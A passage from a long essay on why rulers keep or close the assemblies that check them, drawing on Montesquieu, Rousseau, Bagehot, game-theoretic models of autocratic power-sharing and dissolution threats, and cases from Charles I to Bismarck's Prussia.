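The army requires a separate limit because a king with permanent command of it might use it to collect taxes that nobody had granted. Once a yearly authorisation expires, officers no longer have legal authority to punish deserters. Montesquieu also wanted the legislature to be able to disband a standing army whenever it pleased, and the soldiers to live among the people. He did not want the army to take orders from the legislature, because he expected soldiers to despise an assembly and respect their own officers.

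The English had already made the kind of mistake Montesquieu warned against. In 1685 Parliament granted James II large revenues for life. That November, after members objected to the Catholic officers in his army, he prorogued Parliament and never let it sit again. A foreign invasion helped drive him out three years later, and after 1689 Parliament limited the crown's revenue much more tightly.

Yearly grants also have weaknesses. Refusing to pay for an army harms the country as well as the king, so a legislature can hardly carry out the threat when an enemy is about to land, and the king can get his grant without conceding anything. He may also find it cheaper to buy the members than to do without them, and a yearly vote gives him a reason to buy them every year. Montesquieu predicted that the English system would perish when the legislature became more corrupt than the executive. The king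 would still call such a legislature regularly, so a record of its sittings would not reveal the corruption.

### Rousseau's assemblies that nobody has to call

Montesquieu and Jean-Jacques Rousseau both wrote about the decemvirs, ten men appointed to govern the Roman republic in the fifth century BC while they drew up a code of laws. Montesquieu observed that they held both the consuls' power to assemble the senate and the tribunes' power to convene the people, but convened neither. Rousseau noted that they stayed on for a second year and tried to keep power by forbidding the people's assemblies to meet. According to Roman tradition, they fell when the public revolted after a father killed his daughter Verginia to save her from one of them, though historians doubt many of the details.

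Montesquieu used the decemvirs to show the danger of giving every power to the same men. In *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argued that every government sooner or later does what the decemvirs did. It forbids meetings in the name of public order, treats the resulting silence as consent, and punishes those who speak. It need never announce that it is seizing power, because it appears only to be using its ordinary rights. Rousseau also wrote, in chapter 14 of Book III, that rulers have always dreaded assemblies of the people, since the government's authority lapses while the people are assembled.

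Rousseau's remedy was therefore for some assemblies to meet without a summons from the government. Under Chapter 13 of Book III, the law itself calls the people together on fixed dates, which nobody may cancel or postpone. The magistrates may call extra meetings in an emergency, but any other meeting that they have not called is unlawful and its decisions are void. He gave no general rule for how often the fixed assemblies should meet, except that they should meet more often the stronger the government is.

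Rousseau also fixed the assemblies' opening business, so that a government could not let the people meet and then keep them to trivial matters. The people must first vote separately on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the hands of those now running it.

Rousseau's assembly, unlike the English Parliament, is the whole body of citizens, which he regarded as sovereign, with the government as its servant. He therefore rejected the view, accepted by Locke and Montesquieu, that the executive should have discretion over whether the supreme lawmaking body meets at all. His design also passes Hobbes's test in *De Cive*, under which a people keeps its power between meetings if the day of the next one is fixed.

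A fixed date makes it harder for a ruler to deny that he has blocked an assembly. It does not physically stop him from sending soldiers to close the hall, and Rousseau claimed only that regular assemblies would "prevent or postpone" a seizure of power. Under Locke's arrangement, a king who calls no parliament can say that the public good does not yet require one, and his subjects have to judge his motives. Under Rousseau's, everyone knows by the end of the appointed day whether the assembly has met, and a ruler who prevented it has openly broken the law. People who would resist if others did can also expect their neighbours to have noticed at the same time.

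Rousseau's design gives little protection between scheduled assemblies, because he declared unauthorised meetings void. If assemblies are annual, a government that does something intolerable a month after one may not face the next for eleven months. It could also let the people meet on schedule but intimidate them before they vote.

Rousseau's plan is also difficult to apply in large states. He preferred states small enough for the citizens to meet, and for larger ones he could suggest only that the government and the assembly move from town to town. But a fixed meeting date works without the rest of his theory. The United States Constitution of 1787 required Congress, an assembly of representatives, to meet at least once a year, on a set day in December unless it chose another day by law. The president could call it at other times but could not dissolve it. Locke had mentioned a mixture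 of fixed meetings and executive discretion, though he declined to say whether it was best. This mixture addresses Locke's concern about emergencies and Rousseau's about governments that would rather not be questioned.

### Bagehot and the appeal to voters

The English journalist Walter Bagehot first published *The English Constitution* as essays between May 1865 and January 1867. By then, the House of Commons in effect chose the government. Bagehot described the cabinet as a committee of the legislature, chosen by the Commons to run the country. He thought the close union of executive and legislature made the system work, whereas Montesquieu had admired the English for keeping them apart.

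Unusually, this committee could dissolve the assembly that had chosen it. Formally the monarch dissolved Parliament, but normally did so when the cabinet asked. Bagehot treated the power as a right of appeal. A cabinet that had lost the support of one House of Commons could ask the voters for another, and the new House would decide whether the cabinet stayed in office.

Voters did not always support a government that dissolved the Commons. In March 1857 the Commons censured Lord Palmerston's government over its war in China, and Palmerston called an election and won it. In June 1841 Lord Melbourne's government lost a vote of confidence by one vote and also called an election, but the voters returned a majority for his opponents. The new Commons voted against him in August, and he resigned.

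By nineteenth-century convention, a government could make this appeal only once. If the new House also rejected it, the government had to resign rather than dissolve again. No court would have enforced this rule, but a prime minister who broke it would still have had to ask the hostile new House for the year's taxes and the renewal of the army's legal authority. Montesquieu's yearly grants thus gave the convention practical force.

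Even when an election would follow, the threat of dissolution could make the Commons less willing to oppose the government. Bagehot thought that party leaders kept their majorities together partly by fear, because a member who helped to defeat them might soon lose his seat. He did not regard this as a defect, since he thought an assembly that could dismiss a government at any moment needed some protection against its own whims. But even without a dissolution, this fear can lead to anticipatory restraint, in which a member who wants to avoid an expensive contest in his constituency votes for a policy he thinks wrong or lets an awkward question drop.

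Voters are also imperfect judges of a dispute between a government and the body that oversees it. They have to choose a government for several years, so they may keep a popular one that the Commons was right to censure. The government chooses when to hold the vote, which gives it an advantage over its opponents. Bagehot's voters decided something close to Rousseau's second opening question, whether to leave the present rulers in office. But the law sets the date of Rousseau's vote, while Bagehot's cabinet could call an early one when it expected to win.

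However, a dissolution followed by an election is very different from one followed by nothing. Melbourne took a risk when he dissolved the Commons, because a new House with the same powers would meet within months however people voted. A ruler who closes an assembly and calls no other avoids that risk, since he escapes its inquiries and votes and loses only what he needed from it. An election can also improve an oversight body by removing corrupt members, as Montesquieu saw, whereas a dissolution with no election deprives the public of the good members too.

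For Bagehot's appeal to work, the ruler must also be unable to delay the new assembly or change who may vote for it. Charles II held elections in the late summer of 1679, but the result was unfavourable to him, and he prorogued the new parliament repeatedly, so it did not meet until October 1680. For about a year, the election result made no difference to how he governed.

### What brings an assembly back

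Each of these writers explains only part of how a dissolvable assembly can restrain a ruler, and each supplies something that another's design lacks. Together, their accounts require that the ruler repeatedly need something from the assembly, that the law set a date for the assembly's return, and that someone outside both judge between them.

A ruler who regularly needs money from an assembly has his own reason to call it, so the check can work without anyone having to fight for it. But a king with savings, a foreign subsidy or a good year for customs duties can put off the summons, and his opponents cannot say exactly when he has waited too long. A date set by law gives them a clear deadline. On its own, however, it guarantees only a meeting, and a ruler who wants nothing from the members can ignore what they say. Yearly grants combine the need for money with a deadline, because each grant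 expires on a known date.

An outside judge is necessary when a ruler ignores both the need for an assembly and the date set for it. Locke's judge was a people willing to rebel, but rebellion is so dangerous that a ruler can abuse power a good deal before anyone attempts it. Bagehot's voters could decide the same sort of quarrel at little risk to themselves, and could do so again a few years later. Yet they depended on officials to hold the election and on the losing side to accept the result. If a ruler refused to allow the election or accept its result, the remedy would again be rebellion.

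In his dispute with the parliament of 1626, Charles I was constrained only by his need for money, and he chose to go without it. The Triennial Act of 1641 added a deadline for calling a parliament. King and Parliament still had no judge whom both would accept, and within two years they were at war.

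## Models of why a ruler keeps a body it could close

Suppose a king asks a merchant to lend him money for a war and promises to repay it with interest. Once the war is over, no court will make the king repay, so he gains by defaulting. The merchant foresees this and either refuses to lend or charges a very high rate. Both might have been better off if the king could bind himself to repay. This is the commitment problem, and it arises whenever someone needs others to believe a promise that he will later have reason to break.

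In the spring of 1641, Charles I needed loans to pay the armies in the north of England, but lenders feared that he would dissolve Parliament before it had arranged their repayment. He gave up his right to dissolve that parliament in an act whose preamble mentions this fear, and he could then borrow on better terms.

A ruler may therefore have reason to keep an oversight body because it can hurt him. In 1989 Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this argument about England after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament became able to make the crown honor its debts. The crown then borrowed far more, at lower interest rates. Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* concludes that accepting limits on its power made the crown better at winning wars with France, although wider protection for property also helped. The crown could still lawfully dissolve Parliament, but it could no longer fund itself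 without one.

### Myerson's court

A ruler also makes promises to the people who put him in power. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, imagined an island that yields a steady income to whoever rules it. A leader takes power by defeating the previous ruler in battle, and must then defeat challengers who arrive at random times. His chance of winning depends on how many captains fight for him and how many fight for his rival. A captain joins only if the pay he can expect after a victory makes up for the cost of fighting and the risk of losing.

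Between battles the ruler can collect his income without the captains' help, which tempts him to stop paying them. Whether they believe his promises depends on what happens if he cheats one of them:

- An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately. The cheated captain leaves, but the others do not find out.
- A ruler with a weak court has captains who meet and talk. If he cheats one, none of them will fight for him again, but he keeps power until the next challenger arrives.
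- A ruler with a strong court falls at once if he cheats, because the captains' loss of confidence brings on a challenge immediately.

Myerson's numerical example shows why a leader would choose the court that can destroy him. The island yields 90 a year (reading his unit of time as a year), challengers arrive every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. Suppose every rival has 30 captains. A ruler who also has 30 wins half his battles and must pay each captain 2.5 a year, or 75 in total. With future income discounted, keeping his word is worth 100 to him, while stopping payment and taking the whole 90 a year until the next challenger removes him is worth 360.

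With a weak court, the captains can work out that cheating is worth 360 to the leader and keeping his word only 100. They expect him to cheat, so nobody fights for him and he never wins power. With a strong court, cheating is worth nothing because he would lose the island immediately, so the captains believe him and fight. Just before the battle for power, the leader with a strong court has an even chance of something worth 100, while the others have no chance.

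Weaker rivals make recruiting easier, but only up to a point. In the same example, an absolute leader can recruit nobody once his rivals have more than about 12 captains, and a leader with a weak court can recruit nobody once his rivals have more than about 16. Myerson proves a similar result for a wide range of values, as long as numbers matter enough in battle.

The House of Commons in 1626 resembled a weak court, since it could refuse to help the king in his next crisis but could not remove him. In Myerson's model, the share of revenue that such a court can secure for its members has a ceiling, which is low when crises are rare. With the figures above and even odds in battle, the ceiling is 40 per cent if challengers come every five years and about 14 per cent if they come every fifty.

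Myerson gives a better explanation of why a leader wants a court before he wins power than of why he keeps it afterwards. The ruler in the model has no separate option of closing the court. Myerson observes that even one courtier's unexpected absence can warn the others that something is wrong, so sending them all home would presumably alarm them more. But their alarm endangers the ruler only if they can still act together after leaving.

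Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their courtiers but kept power by making them too suspicious of one another to unite against them. Myerson treats such tyrannies as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged the man they were backing. This may well be true of Stalin's supporters, but the explanation is convenient because it could account for any ruler who turned on his court.

The power to appoint may matter more here than the power to dissolve. Myerson points out that courtiers must have some control over recruitment, because a ruler who can freely replace his supporters has no reason to pay the old ones. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that legislatures and courts cannot easily restrain a dictator because they serve the interests of whoever appoints them. It proposes that the dictator let a political party decide who gets office. If a ruler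 kept his court open but filled it with newcomers, it would still meet regularly but would not protect the people he had made promises to.

Even a strong court protects mainly its own members, because the ruler can cheat people the courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. Myerson thinks the court can also protect a constitution if the ruler's supporters would view a breach of it the same way they would view the ruler cheating one of them. This is more likely where leaders built their following while publicly obeying the constitution than where they built it through bribery or violence.

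### Councils that let allies see the accounts

Myerson's captains know whether the ruler has paid what he owes them. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), Carles Boix and Milan Svolik model allies who cannot be sure he has. A dictator shares power with a group of notables. He knows how much there is to share and decides how much to hand over. The notables see only part of this and must decide whether to rebel. A rebellion succeeds if enough of them join, and the number needed depends on how strong the dictator is.

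When the notables receive a small payment, they may not know whether the year was bad or the dictator stole from them. If they never rebel over a small payment, the dictator can steal every year and claim the harvest was poor, but if they always rebel, they will sometimes overthrow a dictator who kept his word. A council or legislature that meets regularly and reviews the government's business helps them tell the difference. The dictator gives up some chances to cheat in return for fewer mistaken rebellions.

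The council gives the notables information, but the dictator shares with them because they can rebel. If he comes into oil money and builds a guard that they could not defeat, they can still learn at the next meeting that he has robbed them, but he no longer has to fear a rebellion. Boix and Svolik therefore expect such bodies to break down, or never to appear, where the dictator is much more powerful than the notables.

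On this account, a council that has met for thirty years may be better evidence of the strength of the ruler's allies than of its own strength. Allies who could overthrow him might have restrained him without a council, though with more bloodshed. Cross-country studies that compare dictators with and without legislatures must therefore separate the effect of the legislature from the effect of strong allies.

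In *Accessing the State*, Meng doubts that meetings are enough to restrain an autocrat. She argues that institutions restrain him only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and so create people who could challenge him. In her model, an autocrat decides at the start of a two-period game whether to grant this access to a representative of the elite. A member who gets a high post gains money, prestige and followers of his own, and she attributes lasting restraint to this shift in power.

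Boix and Svolik's council works within an existing balance of power, whereas Meng's appointments change it. Her argument suggests that closing a body is more dangerous for the ruler if its members would keep power of their own afterward, as a general on a royal council would keep his regiment. The ruler has little to fear from an adviser whose income and standing came entirely from his seat. For the same reason, a secure ruler will hesitate to give anyone a post that would make closure dangerous.

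### A breach that everyone can recognise

Courtiers and notables can all meet in one room. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Barry Weingast asked how a much larger population could restrain a ruler. His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler moves first and may violate the rights of one group, both or neither. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. A group that resists always loses something by doing so, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

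The ruler does best by attacking one group and leaving the other alone. The victims cannot win without help, and the other group has no immediate reason to join a fight over somebody else's rights. If the three interact repeatedly, each group can defend the other today because it expects the same in return later, and a ruler who foresees this leaves both alone. But the groups can equally well settle into ignoring each other's troubles.

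To defend each other, the groups must agree on what counts as a violation. If one group thinks the ruler has broken the rules and the other thinks he has merely made a harsh decision, the first will resist alone and lose. Weingast saw written constitutions and agreements among elites as ways of settling this beforehand. The fixed meeting dates that Rousseau wanted would serve the same purpose.

Giving a ruler the legal right to close a body can make closing it less risky for him, even when the balance of soldiers and money is unchanged. When Charles I dissolved the parliament of 1626, he broke no rule, so his opponents had a grievance but could not point to a breach that every subject would recognise.

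A ruler's clear breach of the law does not always unite people against him. Charles II broke the law requiring regular parliaments during a period that Weingast used as an example. He was then attacking the Whigs, who had tried to keep his brother James from the throne, and the Tories went along with him. After James became king, he turned on the Tories as well, and leading members of both parties supported the invasion that removed him. The law had made Charles's breach obvious to everyone, but it did not restrain him while one party was content with what he was doing.

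### The threat of dissolution as a bargaining tool

A ruler can also use the body's fear of closure to get his way while leaving it open. Most formal work on this concerns parliamentary democracies, where dissolution means an early election.

Arthur Lupia and Kaare Strøm modelled a parliament of three parties, none with a majority, in *Coalition Termination and the Strategic Timing of Parliamentary Elections* (1995). Two of the parties govern together until an outside event, such as a scandal or an economic recovery, changes how each party would do in an election. The parties can then renegotiate their bargain or form a different coalition, and a majority can vote to dissolve parliament. A party whose prospects have improved will ask its partner for more. Elections are costly, so the stronger party will forgo one if its partner gives it most of what it could hope to win, and the possibility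 of dissolution will have changed what each party gets even though parliament was not dissolved.

In Lupia and Strøm's model, a majority of parliament must agree to dissolve parliament. Becher and Christiansen (2015), in *Dissolution Threats and Legislative Bargaining*, studied prime ministers who can dissolve parliament alone but need someone else's consent to pass a law. Such a prime minister can threaten to call an election unless parliament passes a tax reform, for example. The threat is believable when the government is popular enough to gain from an election. Becher and Christiansen expect such threats mainly from popular prime ministers who are weak in parliament and have a long time to go before the next compulsory election. A prime minister with a secure majority has less need for threats, and members whose term is nearly over lose little from an early election.

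To test the model, Becher and Christiansen compiled a record of dissolution threats in Denmark from 1974 to 2011. Danish prime ministers can call an early election on their own authority, and they usually have to negotiate with several parties. Public support for the government predicted threats, and the relationship depended on the government's strength in parliament and the time left before an election was due, broadly as the model implied. Becher and Christiansen also examined particular disputes in detail.

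These estimates show when prime ministers threaten to dissolve parliament. They are weaker evidence of how much the threats gain them, because a prime minister may threaten when parliament was about to give way anyway, or keep quiet when everyone already understands the risk. The results also come only from Denmark, where voters choose the next parliament and a prime minister's popularity makes the threat believable. A ruler who plans to call no new assembly can make a believable threat without being popular, as long as he can manage without the body's consent.

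More power to dissolve does not always mean more influence. Becher (2018), in *Dissolution Power, Confidence Votes, and Policymaking in Parliamentary Democracies*, compared the power to dissolve parliament with the power to call a confidence vote, in which a government stakes its survival on a bill. Among the 20 democracies he classified, prime ministers had both powers in seven and only the confidence vote in six. In the other seven, they needed the consent of another partisan politician to use either power. He found no clear case of a prime minister with only the power to dissolve.

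Becher's model has three parties and two periods. The prime minister proposes a policy and decides whether to make it a matter of confidence, and the other parties vote. When there is no power to dissolve parliament, a government that loses a confidence vote falls, and a new one forms from the same parliament. A coalition partner may therefore accept a policy it dislikes to keep its influence over what comes next.

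If the prime minister can also dissolve parliament, he may prefer an election after a defeat, and he cannot convincingly promise not to call one. A partner that expects to do well in an election then has less reason to fear the defeat, so it can hold out for more. Under some conditions, the prime minister ends up worse off than he would be without this power. He has the same commitment problem as the king who wants a loan, because he would gain by giving up an option he will be tempted to use.

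### A worked illustration

Suppose, as an invented example, that the overseen party wants to take three actions, worth 10, 30 and 60 to it. The oversight body can block any of them, but the party can close the body at a one-time loss of 35, and every blocked action can then go ahead. Both sides know all the figures, and the party has no easy way around the body while it exists.

If the party closes the body, it gains 100 from the three actions and loses 35, for a net gain of 65. It will keep the body only if doing so yields at least 65.

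| Actions the body blocks | Party's gain if it keeps the body | Party's gain if it closes the body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 | 90 | 65 | Body survives |
| The 30 | 70 | 65 | Body survives |
| The 30 and the 10 | 60 | 65 | Party closes the body |
| The 60 | 40 | 65 | Party closes the body |

The body must let the request worth 60 pass. It can block the 30 alone, but not the 30 and the 10 together, since 40 exceeds 35. To prevent as much as it can, it blocks the 30 and approves the other two. An outsider would see that the body approved two of three requests, including the largest, and might reasonably call it tame, even though it stopped something worth 30.

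Suppose the party can never close the body but can bypass it, and loses 25 each time it does. If the body objects to everything, the party still takes the actions worth 60 and 30, because each is worth more than 25, and gives up only the action worth 10. The body that the party can close prevented a larger action than that.

Yet the permanent body leaves the party worse off. After giving up 25 twice, the party keeps 40 out of a possible 100, compared with 70 under the body it can close. A party that complains bitterly about its overseer may therefore be giving up value to work around the overseer without changing much of what it does.

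The comparison assumes that the party cannot easily bypass the first body. If the party would also lose only 25 by bypassing that body, it would still go ahead with the action worth 30, and the body could stop only the action worth 10, like the permanent one. When a party can either dissolve or bypass a body, the body is limited by whichever option would lose the party less in the case at hand.

It also depends on the party wanting a few large things. Suppose the party wanted to take ten actions, each worth 10 to it, and would lose 35 by closing the body. A body it could close could block only three of them, since blocking a fourth would bring the total to 40. The permanent body could block all ten, because the party would lose 25 by going round it for any one action. Immunity from dissolution is therefore most useful against many small abuses that are each too minor to justify going round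 the body but would together justify closing it.

### Costs that rulers misjudge and costs that change

In the example, everyone knows that the overseen party would lose 35 by closing the body. In practice, the body has to guess how much the party thinks it would lose. If the party thinks it would lose only 25, it will close a body that blocks the 30. A cautious body may therefore block only the 10, which is anticipatory restraint. The party thus gains by making the loss from closure look small, whatever it privately thinks.

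The overseen party can also misjudge how much it will lose by closing the body. Suppose it expects to lose 25, closes the body to gain 30, and then loses 60 because its lenders and officials desert it. The party ends up worse off, but the body is gone and the action has gone ahead. A large potential loss protects a body only if the overseen party foresees it. Most of these models leave little room for such mistakes because their players understand the consequences of their actions, even when they lack some information.

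Repeated disputes also affect whether closing the body is worthwhile. Suppose the body blocks a new action worth 30 to the party every year, and closing it causes a single loss of 35. By the second year, closure has gained the party more than it lost, so a party that plans ahead will close the body in the first. The body can keep blocking only if closing it causes continuing losses, as it did for a king whose taxes expired each year. A burst of bad publicity is a one-time loss, so a party that expects many more disputes can accept it.

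How much a ruler would lose by closing the body also depends on things the body doesn't control. A ruler needs money urgently in war and can save in peace. If he would lose too much by closing his parliament this year, he can give way now and prepare to govern without it later. While he prepares, the body's record looks good even though he is becoming more able to close it.

The models also assume that members of the body have simple aims, usually pay, office or policy. Real members may refuse to let the 60 pass even though they know the ruler will dismiss them, because they think the action is wrong or want the public to see him use force. They then lose the body and fail to stop the action, but they may make the next closure harder. A ruler who expects such refusals cannot rely on fear of dissolution to make members comply.

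A body that expects its leverage over the ruler to weaken does best to use it early to win a concession that is harder to take back, as Parliament did with the act of 1641.

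## Governments that dismissed their parliaments, from Charles I to Weimar

Charles I dissolved his third parliament on 10 March 1629 and did not call another for eleven years. Several later governments also closed or overrode the bodies that checked them, with very different results. The cases can be compared by what each government needed from the body, how it governed without it, how long it did so, and what ended the arrangement.

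### Charles I and the cost of a war

Early in 1629 Charles needed Parliament mainly to pay for wars against France and Spain. He reduced that need by making peace with France in April 1629 and with Spain in November 1630. He still had to pay for a court and a navy, and he could not easily borrow. North and Weingast (1989) point out in *Constitutions and Commitment* that his father borrowed £96,466 for one year in 1617 and that the Crown did not repay it until 1628. By the 1630s, in their account, neither foreign lenders nor the City of London would lend to the Crown. Elizabeth I and James I had also sold about half of the Crown's land.

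Charles therefore turned to old rights that did not require a vote. He collected customs duties that Parliament had not granted him, and he fined landowners more than £170,000 in total for failing to take up knighthoods. Ship money, which coastal towns had traditionally paid in wartime, raised the most. In 1634 he sent the first writs only to seaports, and the next year he extended the tax to every county in England and Wales, according to a note in *Acts of the Royal Government (1630-35)*.

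Ship money raised nearly £200,000 each year from 1635 to 1637, well over 90 per cent of what Charles demanded. World History Encyclopedia puts this at between a quarter and a third of his income. It was about a fifth of the £1 million a year that North and Weingast think the government was spending by then.

Charles relied on county sheriffs to collect ship money from their own neighbours. In July 1637 his Privy Council rebuked the sheriffs of two-thirds of the counties for "slackness and remissness", according to The National Archives' *Ship Money Charles I and his Privy Council*. But most of the overdue money was eventually paid. Taxpayers still owed £20,544 on the 1635 writ in October 1636, and only about £4,500 three years later. John Hampden, a Buckinghamshire landowner, refused outright, and in June 1638 the judges, whom Charles could dismiss, found for the king by only seven to five.

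Ship money collapsed when Charles went to war again. In 1637 he had imposed a new prayer book on Scotland, and in 1639 he marched north against the Scots who had rejected it. In his last ship money writ, late that year, he asked for about £210,000 and received roughly a fifth of it. Counties were already paying to clothe and move his soldiers.

Charles called a parliament, which met on 13 April 1640, and offered to give up ship money in return for twelve subsidies, the standard parliamentary tax. The Commons wanted him to answer their grievances first, and he dissolved the parliament on 5 May. That summer he seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London. In August a Scottish army crossed the border and took Newcastle, and under the truce that followed, he had to pay £850 a day for its upkeep.

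When the next parliament met on 3 November, Charles had the same legal right to dissolve it that he had used in May. But he had no other way to pay the Scots, who could march south if he stopped paying them. Dissolving parliament could now lose him his kingdom, rather than just a grant as in May.

The members used this moment to change the law. The Triennial Act of February 1641 required the Lord Chancellor to summon a parliament if the king let three years pass without one. If the Lord Chancellor failed to do so, the duty passed to the peers, then to the sheriffs, and finally to the voters. In May, Charles gave up his right to dissolve the sitting parliament, and in August he accepted an act that made ship money illegal.

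The act of May 1641 protected Parliament only from the king. In December 1648 the parliamentary army shut out members who wanted to negotiate with Charles, and in April 1653 Oliver Cromwell used musketeers to clear the chamber.

### Charles II and a king who needed little

Charles II had a steadier income than his father and faced a weaker law. The act of 1664 kept the three-year limit but dropped the provisions for summoning a parliament without the king.

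On 28 March 1681 Charles II dissolved his last parliament, at Oxford, after one week, because the Whigs in the Commons were still trying to exclude his brother James. He could afford to do so because he held the customs for life, and growing trade was making them more valuable. Louis XIV of France had also promised him a little under £400,000 over three years. That was roughly a tenth of what North and Weingast estimate his government was spending, so the customs mattered much more than the French money. But Louis was also paying him to stay out of any war against France, and a war was what was most likely to send Charles back to Parliament. To save money, he abandoned Tangier, an expensive garrison in Morocco, early in 1684.

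Charles II passed the three-year limit in March 1684 and still showed no sign of needing a parliament when he died in February 1685. This is the English evidence most favourable to Hobbes.

Charles II also used the interval between parliaments to influence who would sit in the next one. His lawyers challenged the charters of towns that elected members, and he issued new charters that favoured his supporters. North and Weingast report that only one of the 104 members returned by towns with new charters in the mid-1680s was a Whig. The parliament that James II called in 1685 therefore had the same form as earlier ones but contained few critics of the Crown.

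### Why William III kept coming back

William III, who replaced James in 1689, could still dissolve Parliament. According to notes of his conversation that summer, on British History Online, he "had a mind to prorogue it" during a quarrel over his revenue, and talked of dissolving it afterwards and choosing a new one. He dissolved it in February 1690.

The new House of Commons did not give William the customs for life either. Parliament granted them for six months, then another six, then one year, then four, then five (Cox 2012, *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*). Whigs and Tories agreed on keeping the grants short, so he could not get better terms by changing the majority.

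Cox measured how much of a king's income Parliament could threaten to end:

Share at risk = T × (1 + r)⁻ⁿ ÷ (P + T)

Here T is the yearly revenue that Parliament could end, P is the yearly revenue it could not, n is the number of years before it could act, and r is the rate at which the king discounted future money, which Cox set at 10 per cent. For William, T was about £2.2 million and P about £0.7 million. If Parliament could act within a year, the threat was worth £2.0 million of his £2.9 million income, or 69 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for James II. Part of the difference came from the war with France, which brought William temporary taxes that James had not needed, but William also lacked the lifetime customs revenue that had made James secure.

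These were the time-limited grants that Montesquieu later admired. In 1689 Parliament also passed a Mutiny Act, which forbade the king to keep an army without its consent and soon became an annual measure. No Mutiny Act was in force for some years after 1698, yet Parliament still met every year. This suggests that the expiring taxes did more than the army law to ensure that Parliament met.

Refusing the king money in wartime was still hard, and Cox argues that members of the Commons solved this problem by targeting ministers. The king had to act on advice, a minister had to answer for that advice, and the Commons could threaten to withhold money until the minister left. Members rarely had to carry out the threat because the king preferred losing a minister to losing tax revenue.

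North and Weingast put more weight on fear. They argue that later kings kept to the settlement partly because Parliament, which had removed two kings within living memory, might remove a third. Cox doubts that this threat restrained kings much from year to year, because deposing a king was too dangerous a response to misspent money. His argument is stronger for ordinary disputes, though the memory of 1688 may still have discouraged anyone from trying to rule without Parliament altogether.

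The dispute over borrowing shows how the grants constrained William. The Commons had wanted a veto over new royal debt since at least 1682, and William resisted it for four years. He gave way in 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of his customs grants was about to run out.

William III had also vetoed a bill for regular elections that year, but he accepted a similar one in 1694. Parliament has sat every year since 1689, although the Crown kept its legal power to dissolve and prorogue it. The Supreme Court heard a challenge to a prorogation in 2019. North and Weingast write that after the revolution the Crown no longer called or disbanded Parliament "at its discretion alone". This is too strong as a description of the law, but in practice a king who dismissed one parliament soon had to face another.

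Many landowners needed a private act of Parliament before they could sell or lease family land. *I Intend Therefore to Prorogue* (Dimitruk, 2018) finds that these bills failed when a monarch suddenly closed a session between 1660 and 1702. A king who closed Parliament to silence his critics therefore also disrupted the affairs of people who had no quarrel with him.

### Whether lenders noticed

North and Weingast's main evidence that the new arrangements bound the Crown is its borrowing. In 1688 it owed about £1 million, and it had been paying between 6 and 30 per cent on small short-term loans. By 1697 it owed nearly £17 million, or about 40 per cent of national income. The interest on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in 1731. Lenders presumably lent far more at lower rates because they had become more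 confident of getting their money back.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, dispute the claim about interest rates. They find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of war, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that gave property less protection. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

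This is a serious objection to any claim that the revolution quickly made English credit cheap, but a weaker one to the claim that it made credit available. Cox replies that a lender who distrusts a king will usually lend him less, or for a shorter time, rather than charge a higher rate, which only gives the king more reason to default. He also distinguishes voluntary long-term loans to the Crown from other loans. Voluntary long-term lending hardly existed before 1693, so there is no earlier rate to compare. The rate fell from about 13.5 per cent in 1694 to 8.5 per cent in 1699, and by 1715 the long-term debt was almost £30 million.

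*The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market* (Li, 2019) compares the yields buyers demanded on the same debt when Charles II was paying interest and after Parliament authorised it. Charles stopped repaying more than £1 million of loans in 1672 and later paid interest on them for a time. Years without any payment followed before Parliament authorised interest again. Buyers then considered the debt safer than when Charles was paying, and accepted a lower yield, which soon approached what they could earn elsewhere.

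The evidence on quantities and Li's evidence on yields make it likely that lenders trusted the new arrangement more. This evidence does not isolate the reason, because the war, the Bank of England and new taxes all came within a few years of each other. But lenders evidently did not require a parliament that the king could not dissolve, since he kept that power throughout.

### Maupeou and the French parlements

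The French parlements were courts of appeal with a political role. A royal edict did not take full effect in a region until its parlement had registered it, and the judges could delay registration while they sent the king their objections. The king could override them at a formal session, though they might then protest or stop hearing cases. The judges owned their posts, which they had bought or inherited, so he could not simply replace them with friendlier men.

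Louis XV needed the parlements to register taxes and run the courts. In December 1770 his chancellor, René de Maupeou, issued an edict that restricted their right to resist, and the judges of the Parlement of Paris stopped work. On the night of 19 January 1771 musketeers went to their homes and demanded a written yes or no on returning to duty. Most refused to return, and Maupeou exiled them, confiscated their posts, and set up new courts with salaried judges.

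He then did much the same to the provincial parlements. With more compliant judges in place, the finance minister, Joseph Terray, could raise more money, and in November 1771 he made a one-twentieth tax on income permanent. The new courts were unpopular, and many lawyers boycotted them at first, but they functioned, and Terray brought some order to the royal finances.

The arrangement ended after Louis XV died on 10 May 1774. His grandson Louis XVI, who was nineteen and anxious to begin well with the public, dismissed Maupeou and Terray in August and restored the old parlements in November. Nobody knows how long the new courts would have survived if Louis XV had lived, but the government did not give them up for lack of money.

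The Crown's second attempt to curb the parlements was much less successful. In 1787 the restored Parlement of Paris resisted new taxes, arguing that only the Estates-General, a national assembly that had last met in 1614–15, could consent to them. In May 1788 the government tried to strip the parlements of their political role. By August it was short of money and had suspended some payments, and by the end of September the judges had returned. The Crown had at least as much legal authority over them as in 1771, but it now needed loans from people who sided with the judges.

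### Bismarck's four years without a budget

The Prussian conflict began when King William I wanted a larger army, with three years' service for conscripts, and the liberals who controlled the lower house of parliament refused to fund it on his terms. In March 1862 they demanded a more detailed budget, and he dissolved the house. Voters elected even more of his opponents. On 23 September the new house voted 308 to 11 to remove the money for the army reform, and the king turned to Otto von Bismarck to head the government.

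The Prussian constitution of 1850 required the king and both houses of parliament to agree on a budget law every year, but it had no rule for what should happen if they failed to agree. Bismarck claimed that this was a gap, and that the king, who had granted the constitution, could fill it by continuing to run the state. Parliament's defenders replied that a government with no budget law had no right to spend.

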